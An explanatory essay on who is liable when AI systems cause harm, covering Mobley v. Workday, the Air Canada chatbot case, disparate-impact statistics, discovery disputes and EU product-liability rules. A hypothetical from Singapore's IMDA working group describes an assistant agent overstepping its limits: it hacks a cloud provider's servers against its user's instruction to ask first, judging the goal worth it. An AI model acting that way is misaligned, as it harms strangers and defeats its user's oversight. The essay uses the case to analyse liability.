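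The disability ruling concerned Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. In March, Lin dismissed her claim because the complaint did not explain how a screening tool could detect either condition, according to Heather Bussing in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The new complaint alleged that the tools could infer illness from proxies such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery. Lin let the claim go ahead, but the ruling is weak evidence about what the tools can infer, because Workday had objected mainly that the theory went beyond the changes Lin had permitted to the complaint.

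No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The July 2024 ruling addressed only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, made a plausible claim. A 2026 ruling allowed Workday to withhold its bias-testing data. The latest decision listed on Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page, reported on 6 July 2026, denied Workday an immediate appeal over the age claims.

### The defence that the machine decided by itself

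A firm might accept that it built or deployed the system but argue that the machine made the harmful choice. This defence has a poor record. The Dutch tax authority tried it in the benefits case and failed, because European data protection law places the duty on the organisation that controls the processing, whatever its model does.

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Under the policy on another page of the website, the discount was not available after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal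 entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, and a question-answering chatbot is much simpler than an AI agent. But the UK taskforce also concludes that a business cannot avoid responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

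California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. For example, a company whose agent wiped a client's records could not plead that the agent acted by itself, but it could still argue that it took reasonable care and that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. In a negligence case, the barred argument and the permitted ones rely on much the same facts, so the statute may change less than its wording suggests.

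### Objective standards for systems without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, offer a more general answer in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew. Current AI systems do not have intentions as people do, so a firm could escape liability by replacing its employees with software. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the system's behaviour by objective standards and holding the people and companies behind it responsible. A court could presume that the system intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or apply a standard of conduct such as reasonable care or strict liability.

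In defamation law, for example, American public figures must show that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The rule is meant to protect people's freedom to discuss public affairs without fear of lawsuits. Ayres and Balkin argue that software has no such freedom to protect, and that a program that produces false accusations is more like a badly designed product than a careless journalist. *Mobley* illustrates their concern about rules that depend on a defendant's state of mind. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because the complaint did not show that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, and awareness of unequal effects would not have been enough.

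Foreseeability is the weak point of this proposal, as it is of negligence law, because agents can do things that nobody anticipated. IMDA's paper, which draws on a working group of more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta, gives a partial reply. Negligence law generally requires a defendant to foresee the type of harm, not the exact way it happens. If a company's trading agent steals from other users' accounts, the company may not have foreseen the theft, but it could have foreseen that a trading agent might cause financial loss. Some members went further and argued that developers and deployers know agents behave unpredictably and accept that risk when they give agents more freedom.

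The first reply seems right for most agents with a defined job. The second would make almost any harm foreseeable, because it requires only knowing that something might go wrong. The working group itself doubted that courts could rely on foreseeability without naming a type of harm, and for a general-purpose assistant the list of possible harms is very long. The objection does not apply to the strict liability part of Ayres and Balkin's proposal, since strict liability does not depend on foresight. Their proposal answers the problem of intent well, but a legislature or court would still have to choose between reasonable care and strict liability, and that choice decides who bears the harms nobody foresaw.

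### Harm with many contributors

Even a clear standard does not settle who pays when several firms built and ran the agent. IMDA's working group examined this question using a hypothetical user, Alice. She uses a personal assistant from Company Y that can operate a computer, and Y's terms make users responsible for anything it does. Alice gives it access to a document of her personal details, stored with a cloud company, Z, and tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or drastic. One evening she asks it to book a popular class that opens at midnight. Z is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers. The attack prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. The agent's written reasoning shows that it judged the hack to be a high-impact step but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might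 fill up.

| Party | What it controls | What reasonable care might have required |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and built-in limits | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosing known gaps |
| Supplier of the browser tool | How the tool works and who can use it | Perhaps blocking sites known to be harmful, although the tool itself worked correctly |
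| Company Y | Design, testing and approval features | Testing for unsafe behaviour and giving users effective ways to oversee the agent |
| Alice | Instructions and supervision | The instructions she gave, and perhaps more monitoring than a lay user could sustain |
| Cloud company Z | Its own security | The industry-standard protection it had, and perhaps defences against AI agents |

The group saw that the hack could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care, in which case Z would recover nothing in negligence. If Y had been careless, Z would still have to show that Y owed it a duty of care. Courts hesitate to impose duties towards everyone a product might affect, and an agent with a browser could affect almost anyone online. The agent's written reasoning might help prove what caused the hack, but it may be unreliable. Contracts could divide the loss in advance between the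 parties that signed them, but they would not bind Z's customers, and firms with more bargaining power could shift the risk to users like Alice.

The UK taskforce is more confident about existing law. Its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, was published on 7 July 2026 and covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind courts but may influence them, because the taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is the senior civil judge in England and Wales. It concludes that English law can handle most AI harms without a special regime. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm further down the chain that they could not foresee, but greater autonomy makes their liability more likely, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that developers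 might also be liable for creating a "source of danger". Both lines of reasoning apply to an agent like Alice's, so under the statement it is open to argument whether the model developer would be liable.

According to the Law Gazette, the statement concedes that "liability gaps" may appear when claimants cannot prove what caused an autonomous system's decision. The final version discusses material contribution, a doctrine that could help. In some cases it lets a claimant succeed by showing that a defendant's breach contributed materially to the harm, even if other causes did too. The claimant must still identify a breach, so the doctrine would not help Z if everyone had been careful.

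Singapore's working group also considered making a defined group of firms, such as the model developer, Y and any business deployer, strictly liable together. A victim could claim from any of them, or from one firm named in advance by law, and that firm would recover shares from the others. Some members objected that strict liability treats careful and careless firms alike. This objection seems weak under the care model, because a careful firm has fewer accidents and so pays less. The members' concern about open-ended losses is more serious, since one agent can harm many strangers. The group suggested capping damages or restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products.

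How the firms divide the damages afterwards also affects safety. The company in the care model could spend $1 million a year on a check that would reduce expected harm by $1.5 million. If the law always split damages equally between the company and the model developer, the check would save the company only $0.75 million, so the company would not buy it. If the company had to bear the whole loss whenever it had skipped the check, skipping it would cost $2 million a year in expected damages, so the company would buy it. But someone would then have to examine each firm's conduct, as in a negligence case. Under the working group's design, the victim would already have the money by then, and the firms, which hold the logs and design records, would argue about fault among themselves.

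## Proving a harmful outcome with statistics

Derek Mobley's hundred or so rejections prove little by themselves. If every employer turned down 98% of its applicants, about 13% of people who applied for a hundred jobs would be rejected from all of them by chance. To show that a screening tool caused harm, a claimant has to compare how different groups of applicants fared.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), a ruling in Mobley's case, lists three things the claimant must establish at the first step: a specific practice or selection criterion, a significant disparity that disadvantages a protected group, and a causal link between the two. A claimant could identify a practice by alleging that the employer drops everyone the software scores as "low", but not by alleging that hiring is generally unfair.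 The causal link matters because a disparity can have other causes, such as a recruiter's own preferences or a tendency among older people to apply for more competitive jobs.

### Impact ratios and standard errors

The usual measure of a disparity is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The rule covers race, sex and ethnic groups but not age, so it serves only as an analogy in age cases.

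A ratio cannot show whether the gap is more than luck. For that, statisticians divide the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance would typically produce if both groups really had the same prospects. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the usual formula:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20.

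Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 15% of the older group and 20% of the younger. The impact ratio is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. The overall pass rate is 17.5%, so the standard error of the difference in pass rates is about 0.017. The gap of 0.05 is therefore about 2.9 standard errors. The table compares this result with two others.

| Applicants in each group | Older pass rate | Younger pass rate | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors | Odds of so large a gap by chance |
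|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15% | 20% | 0.75 | 2.9 | 1 in 300 |
| 100 | 15% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 in 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.8% | 20% | 0.99 | 3.5 | 1 in 2,500 |

With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance. If the claimant has identified the practice and shown that it caused the gap, the employer must justify the tool. With 100 in each group, the ratio is the same, but only five fewer older people passed, which could easily happen by chance. A court would probably want more data before requiring the employer to justify the tool. The same gap would become statistically significant at about 440 applicants in each group, so an employer that hires rarely may never have enough applicants for a claimant to show that the gap is significant.

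With a million in each group, chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but the older applicants' pass rate is only a fifth of a percentage point lower. A court could reasonably find this too small to matter, although 2,000 more older people would have passed at the younger group's rate. A ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee that the employer will avoid liability. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises EEOC guidance which warned that a procedure could satisfy the four-fifths rule and still have an unlawful effect, and that courts might need other tests. The EEOC later deleted its guidance on algorithms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

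The four-fifths rule comes from the hiring guidelines that the EEOC plans to withdraw. In its agenda, the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, the National Law Review reported in July. Withdrawal would remove a familiar threshold, but claimants could still offer courts the ratio and the significance test as evidence of a disparity.

### The age claims in Mobley

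In February 2025 Mobley asked Judge Lin to let other applicants aged 40 and over join his age claim in a collective action, a group lawsuit that each member chooses to enter. Lin agreed on 16 May. The order was preliminary, and Mobley only had to make substantial allegations that the applicants were similarly situated. Its main effect was to let him notify them of the case.

Lin's central reason was that common proof could settle whether Workday's system put applicants over 40 at a disadvantage. If it did, the same statistics would prove it for every member of the group, and if it didn't, all their claims would fail. She treated the system as a single policy, even though employers could switch its features on or off and decide how much weight to give the results.

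Workday objected that the system's effect might vary between employers, for example because one tool allegedly learned from each employer's existing staff. Lin replied that large disparate-impact cases nearly always include some units with a bigger gap than others, and some with no gap. In an earlier case about promotions at the retailer Costco, the company's expert wanted to examine each region separately, but the court found this unpersuasive, partly because senior management set Costco's promotion practices.

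The applicants' qualifications also varied, and Workday pointed out that some did not meet the minimum requirements of jobs they had applied for. Lin held that the first step does not require applicants to show they were qualified. The injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms, which an applicant can suffer without being the best candidate. Qualifications might still affect who can claim damages.

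Workday also warned that notices might go to hundreds of millions of people, saying that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software since September 2020. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. She also noted that the estimate ignored the limits on who belonged to the group. The 1.1 billion figure counts all rejections on the platform, including those in which Workday's AI played no part, so it does not measure harm.

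With 100 million applications in each group and pass rates near 20%, a gap of about one hundredth of a percentage point would be statistically significant, so significance would be almost worthless as a filter. The dispute would then be about whether the gap was big enough to matter. The significance test also assumes that applications are independent. Many people apply repeatedly, and a tool that marks someone down once will probably do so again, so the test overstates the certainty.

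The claim also depended on whether the federal age statute lets job applicants, as well as employees, sue over disparate impact. Workday argued that it does not, citing decisions by the full Seventh and Eleventh Circuits and Congress's failure to pass amendments that would have covered applicants. Lin ruled for the applicants on 6 March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). She followed a 2017 decision from her own district and found the EEOC's long-standing interpretation persuasive, although the Supreme Court had since told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Courts in Chicago and Atlanta are bound by the Seventh and Eleventh Circuit decisions, so statistics that support an applicant's claim in San Francisco could be useless in those cities.

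By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the collective. Workday then asked Lin to dissolve it and to deny a separate request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. Lin will examine the evidence more closely this time, and much of the dispute is about whom and what to count.

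### Whom to count

The May 2025 order limits the collective to people whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened. The result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire, and it must have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. The order excludes people whom an employer screened using only its own criteria. Workday now argues that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI assessed them.

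The order left open what counts as a recommendation. One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Suppose it rates 10% of older applicants and 15% of younger ones as strong, and another 30% of each group as good. If only "strong" counts as a recommendation, the impact ratio is 0.67. If "good" counts too, the rates are 40% and 45% and the ratio is 0.89. With 1,000 people in each group, both gaps are statistically significant, but only the first ratio is below four-fifths. The better cut-off is the one recruiters use, which may differ between employers.

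Pooling results across employers can affect the findings even more. Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions, screened between 2018 and 2022 by the vendor pymetrics, which scores people on how they play online games. Overall, the tools recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested positions separately, the tools had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. The positions with adverse impact received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. If the tools had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the group with the highest rate, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced.

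*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Bana's explanation of how averages conceal disparities within individual jobs. A tool might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs. Suppose older applicants pass at 30% for the warehouse job and 10% for the finance job, while younger applicants pass at 20% for both. If each group applies to the two jobs in equal numbers, both groups have a pooled pass rate of 20%, but the finance job alone has an impact ratio of 0.5.

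Pooling can also create a disparity that no employer's tool produced. Suppose 40% of applicants pass for one job and 10% pass for another, regardless of age. If 200 older people apply for the easier job and 800 for the harder one, 160 of them pass. If 800 younger people apply for the easier job and 200 for the harder one, 340 pass. The older group's pooled pass rate is then 0.47 times the younger group's, even though the two groups had the same pass rate for each job.

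Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, partly because discrimination is assessed job by job under American guidelines. This is sensible for an employer, but splitting the data makes each sample smaller, and testing hundreds of positions will produce some apparent disparities by chance. Without the researchers' correction for this, 17.6% of positions would have shown an adverse impact on Black applicants.

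Lin's willingness to consider the net effect across employers also makes sense in a case against a vendor, because the challenged practice is the vendor's system. The best analysis would probably compare older and younger applicants within each position and then combine the results. That would remove the distortion caused by who applied for which job, though opposite biases in different jobs could still cancel out. Workday replies that there is no single system to measure, because two different companies built the three challenged features, trained them on different data, and let each customer configure them.

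Missing demographic data can also change the result. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people had reported it. They expect their results to understate the problem. Gerchick and colleagues also warn that a tool that appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule might fail it if the missing applicants were counted.

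If the original example also included 400 applicants of unknown age, 100 of whom passed, the result would depend on how old they were. If all 400 were older, the pass rate for older applicants would rise to 17.9%, the ratio would be 0.89 and the gap would no longer be significant. If all 400 were younger, the ratio would fall to 0.70. A court that ignored these applicants would be assuming that they resembled the people who gave their age. That assumption is doubtful, because older applicants who fear bias have a reason to leave out dates that reveal their age.

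Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years or work history could often be used instead. Graduation year is a reasonable proxy for most people, but it misclassifies those who studied late. Official data on race and sex may also become scarcer, because the EEOC (2026) proposed in July 2026 to end employers' annual reports on both. Those reports cover employees, so they could not have filled the gaps in applicant records, but they give outsiders a rough idea of where to look.

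Even a well-measured gap between older and younger applicants doesn't show what caused it. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants to any employer are rejected or hear nothing. A more informative test would compare the size of the age gap at employers that used the feature and those that didn't, or before and after employers switched it on.

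With a conventional model, researchers can also rerun the software to separate its effect from the effect of who happened to apply. A pymetrics model always gives the same answer for the same data, so Bommasani and colleagues were able to have the vendor score 939 applicants on 495 models, including models for jobs they had never sought. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models.

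### What to measure when an agent does the work

An AI agent that only scored applications could face the same tests. They become harder to apply when the agent decides how to do the job, and the first difficulty is identifying the practice. An agent might look for supervisors on a careers site one week and through former colleagues the next. A court could follow Lin's approach and treat the use of the agent as one policy. The employer would argue that each search was a separate practice. If the court agreed and divided the 1,000 older and 1,000 younger applicants among ten methods, each method would have about 100 applicants in each group, and the same gap would equal 0.9 standard errors instead of 2.9.

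Updates cause a similar problem even if the agent's instructions never change. Strydom (2026) points out in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the product now running may not be the one the employer configured. Workday bought another screening company, HiredScore, after Mobley sued, and the court has treated HiredScore's features as part of the same platform. Courts should probably be slow to accept that every update starts a new practice, because that rule would let a deployer avoid statistical proof by changing its agent often.

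When an agent searches for candidates itself, there may be no applicants to count. The comparison group is every suitable person the agent could have found, and somebody has to estimate its makeup. Suppose 30% of the people the agent contacts are over 40. If people over 40 make up 40% of the suitable candidates, the impact ratio is 0.64, but if they make up 33%, it is 0.87. The people the agent overlooked are also unlikely to know there was a search.

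A negotiation produces a price or a set of terms instead of a pass or a rejection. A claimant could compare the average prices that an agent offers to different groups, but the other side's bargaining also affects those prices. It would be more reliable to run the agent repeatedly against the same scripted customer, changing only a detail that signals age or race. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes auditing individual hiring decisions to supplement group measures by locating and explaining the disparities they reveal. Testers of a negotiating agent would need many runs because it may act differently each time. If it offered a discount to one version of the customer 15% of the time and to the other 20% of the time, detecting the difference would take roughly 440 runs per version, which is feasible with software. But the agent may behave differently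 with real customers than with a scripted one.

Bommasani and colleagues also counted how often the same person was rejected everywhere, which can be measured without reference to a protected group. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from pymetrics, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. In an earlier experiment, researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, and the rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. The two sets of jobs differed, so the comparison is imperfect. Similar counts could reveal whether agents built on one model keep refusing the same supplier or borrower, but disparate-impact law does not prohibit such repeated refusals unless a protected group suffers disproportionately.

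For an agent that writes code, the natural measure is how often it causes serious damage, which might be compared with the rate for human programmers doing similar work. Suppose humans cause an outage in one task per thousand and the agent in three. The four-fifths rule would miss the difference, because the success rates are 99.9% and 99.7%, a ratio of 0.998. The significance test would detect it, but only after the humans and the agent had each done about 3,800 tasks, by which time the agent would have caused 11 or 12 outages. Once known, the agent's error rate could help a harmed client argue that the deployer should have chosen another system or supervised this one more closely.

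## Getting the evidence out of the firm that holds it

Calculating a disparity in a tool's results requires records of who applied, how the tool assessed them and which groups they belonged to. The vendor and the employers hold most of those records. A rejected applicant typically has only a form email and may not know that software was involved in the decision. The National Law Review quotes Erin Kistler, who is suing the hiring-software company Eightfold, as telling the *New York Times* that she deserved to know what the company was collecting about her and sharing with employers. Applicants who know even less than Kistler are unlikely to sue.

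In an American lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other during discovery. But claimants usually have to file a plausible complaint first, which can mean describing software they have never seen, as Jill Hughes had to do in her disability claim against Workday. Missing evidence also weakens deterrence, because it lowers the chance that a firm is held liable (q in Shavell's model).

### The discovery dispute in Mobley

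Derek Mobley's lawyers first had to find out which employers had used the challenged tools. The collective covers only people whose applications Workday's AI assessed, and applicants could not tell which employers had enabled the AI features. In July 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled them. The plaintiffs then proposed giving everyone who wanted to join the collective a list of all employers that had used Workday's services, so they could identify those they had applied to. Workday objected that this would be unfair to its customers and could damage its competitive position, HR Dive reported. Lin accepted that publishing a general customer list might do harm, and instead had Workday send a list of the employers that had enabled AI features to an outside administrator, who would check each person's eligibility. This protected the customers, but applicants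 still could not check for themselves whether an employer had used the AI.

The plaintiffs also wanted Workday's bias tests and its customers' applicant data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the US District Court for the Northern District of California handles discovery disputes in the case and first considered these requests in May 2025. Workday told the court that the requested data on the group membership of people in its bias evaluations did not exist, and Beeler accepted this. She asked both sides for fuller arguments about Workday's internal audits and the applicant data. The plaintiffs did not file theirs that year.

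By January 2026 Workday was complaining that the plaintiffs had neglected discovery, and Lin largely agreed. A week before their request for nationwide classes was due, the plaintiffs had asked for six more months. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". They had received a customer list on 7 October 2025 but had not sent a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, to anyone on it. They had apparently left whole batches of Workday's documents unopened for months. Lin questioned whether they could represent the class adequately without more lawyers. But she noted that Workday had not finished handing over its documents, and she cancelled the deadline.

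Beeler ruled on the main requests on 29 May 2026. She refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data or its customers' applicant data, but ordered it to produce reports on its own workforce (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

The bias tests stayed secret because of attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers about legal advice. Privilege does not normally cover underlying facts, so a company cannot hide a safety fault by telling its lawyer about it. The plaintiffs argued that test data are such facts, and that Workday's lawyers were really giving business advice. Favro's *AI Governance* reports that Beeler disagreed, because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data to advise the company and disclosing them could reveal the lawyers' thinking. Workday had also restricted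 the data, code and results to people who needed them for that advice. Beeler thought the tests had some value as evidence, but privilege protects even relevant material.

Workday tells customers in its public "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising the tests. Beeler disagreed, because the company had mentioned only that the tests existed. *Why the May 29 Workday Ruling Should Change How HR Teams Pick* (Gafni, 2026) reports that Workday did not claim privilege over a 2023 audit of its Spotlight tool, which an outside consultant carried out under New York City's bias-audit law. PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday also had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, but Gafni mentions only that Workday disclosed data over which it claimed no privilege.

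The ruling on applicant data depended on Workday's contracts. A party to a federal lawsuit has to produce evidence in its possession, custody or control. Under Workday's standard agreement, customers own their data. Workday may disclose it when the law requires, but a customer can ask a court to stop the disclosure. Beeler concluded that Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand and so did not control it. The plaintiffs could still subpoena the employers, but some they had approached told them to ask Workday instead. Beeler urged the two sides to reach an agreement. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, according to Bot Mutiny, so collecting data from one employer at a time would be slow.

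Workday did have to produce its own workforce filings because it hires with the same tools it sells. Beeler reasoned that the filings could show what the company knew about possible disparities. These filings are a poor substitute for applicant data, since the standard federal report covers only employees and omits their ages. The documents Workday prepared as a federal contractor may contain more about applicants.

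Workday's November 2026 challenge to the collective relies on gaps in the evidence, such as the missing ages. The discovery rulings probably caused some of those gaps, and the plaintiffs' slow start caused others.

### Testing in secret, or not at all

After these rulings, a vendor can advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results from the people it may have harmed. Favro advises companies seeking the same protection to have lawyers direct the testing and to limit who sees the results. This can reduce safety, because the engineers who could fix a biased tool may not learn what the tests found.

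A reasonable argument for privilege, however, is that firms will test more often and more honestly if the results cannot be used against them. Suppose testing is free and a vendor thinks there is a 20% chance that its tool is unlawfully biased. If it is, past applicants already have claims worth $50 million, and future applicants will have claims worth another $50 million unless the vendor spends $5 million on a repair. Claimants have a 30% chance of proving the bias without the vendor's test results and a 90% chance with them.

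| Legal position | Expected cost if the vendor doesn't test | Expected cost if it tests and repairs any bias | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants can obtain the results | 20% × 30% × $100m = $6m | 20% × (90% × $50m + $5m) = $10m | No |
| The results are privileged | $6m | 20% × (30% × $50m + $5m) = $4m | Yes |
| Claimants can obtain the results, and missing tests count against the vendor, raising the claimants' chance to 90% | 20% × 90% × $100m = $18m | $10m | Yes |

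The vendor would rather not test without privilege, because the results would help past applicants prove their claims. Privilege leads it to test but also weakens its reason to fix any bias it finds. Repairing bias found in a privileged test saves only $15 million in expected claims (30% × $50m), so the vendor would leave the bias in place if the repair cost $20 million. If claimants could obtain the results, the same repair would save $45 million and the vendor would make it.

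Counting missing tests against the vendor avoids this trade-off, although a vendor with a fair tool and poor records might then lose a case it should have won. Giving claimants better access to applicant data would also help. If they had a 60% chance of proving bias from that data alone, not testing would cost the vendor an expected $12 million, so it would test even though claimants could obtain the results. Privilege over the vendor's tests would also matter much less if claimants could run their own. The harm in *Mobley* comes from the two rulings together, but the one about control of the applicant data seems more damaging.

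American law puts some pressure on employers to keep records. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that a claimant or agency may be able to infer adverse impact when an employer fails to keep data on it. But for federal agencies, that inference comes from hiring guidelines that the EEOC plans to withdraw, and it applies to the employer that uses a test rather than the vendor that builds it.

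### Credit-reporting law as another way in

Kistler and a second applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to obtain the scores without having to prove discrimination. They sued Eightfold in January 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a federal law on consumer reports, including background reports for employers, and under similar California law. Eightfold's software rates an applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5. The plaintiffs allege that employers often reject low-scoring applicants before a person looks at their applications, and that Eightfold uses social media profiles, location data and online activity without applicants' consent. Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses information that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide.

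If the scores are consumer reports, an employer would need an applicant's written permission before obtaining one and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant could then dispute any errors. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* explains that Eightfold would also have to obtain certifications from employers. These are process rules, so the plaintiffs do not have to show that the scores were biased or even wrong. A wilful violation carries damages of $100 to $1,000 per applicant, or $100 million to $1 billion for a million applicants.

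The disclosures could also help with outcome claims. Applicants know their own ages, so if enough of them obtained and pooled their scores, they could supply the link between age and score that is missing in *Mobley*. The sample would be skewed, because most of the reports would go to people employers meant to reject, but it might still support a complaint and justify a request for the full data.

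The FCRA claim may fail on the Act's definitions, which cover companies that assemble or evaluate information about consumers to supply reports to third parties. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, suggests that Eightfold may not be such a company, or may fall within an exemption for information about a company's own dealings with the consumer. The case moved from state to federal court and was still at the pleading stage in April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In July, Eightfold argued in its reply brief supporting dismissal that it sells software, not reports, and does not build dossiers from outside sources (MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026)). That argument would be weaker for a vendor whose agent searched the web for information about candidates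 on its own.

### European rules on missing evidence

European courts generally give claimants less access to the other side's documents than American courts do, but EU law lets courts hold a firm's silence against it. Under the EU's discrimination directives, a claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that if employees could not understand a pay system, and women earned less on average across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove that the system was fair. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant had no right to information about the person who got the job, but that a judge could treat an employer's refusal to give any information as one of the facts supporting a presumption of discrimination.

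A tribunal in Bologna applied the burden-shifting rule to an algorithm in December 2020, in a case that three trade unions brought against the delivery company Deliveroo. Riders booked the next week's shifts on Mondays at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., and those with the best scores chose first. The scores depended on how reliably riders turned up for their shifts and how often they worked at the busiest times. Riders who missed a shift without cancelling early enough could lose points whatever their reason, so those who joined a strike could get less work later.

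Deliveroo disputed this but never showed exactly how the algorithm worked, and the tribunal counted that against it. The tribunal also noted that the system excused absences in two situations, including when the platform had failed, so Deliveroo could have programmed it to consider other reasons. It found indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, and awarded the unions €50,000. The unions won without statistics, the source code or an individual rider who had lost shifts.

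The same approach would be harder for an applicant in Mobley's position. Deliveroo had told its riders roughly what affected their scores, which gave the unions facts to start from, but a rejected applicant who knows nothing about the tool still has to find something that suggests discrimination. The European rule helps most when a claimant already has a reasonable suspicion that the firm could answer but chooses not to.

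The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies a similar idea to defective products, including software. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut the presumption. The directive also covers defects that arise after sale while the manufacturer still controls the product, for example because it failed to supply a security update.

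The court can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. If a consumer's AI assistant deleted their family photographs and its developer refused to release the logs, the consumer would not have to explain what went wrong inside the model.

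Lawyer-directed testing may also give less protection in Europe. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. National disclosure rules will vary. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's bill would let courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's covers only existing evidence and excludes fines for refusing. In Finland, the main penalty for withholding evidence would therefore be the presumption of a defect.

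The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. By August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Reed Smith counted another twelve states with draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands closest to adopting theirs. The remaining twelve had published no draft and look likely to miss the deadline. Until a late state acts, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive in a lawsuit against a private company.

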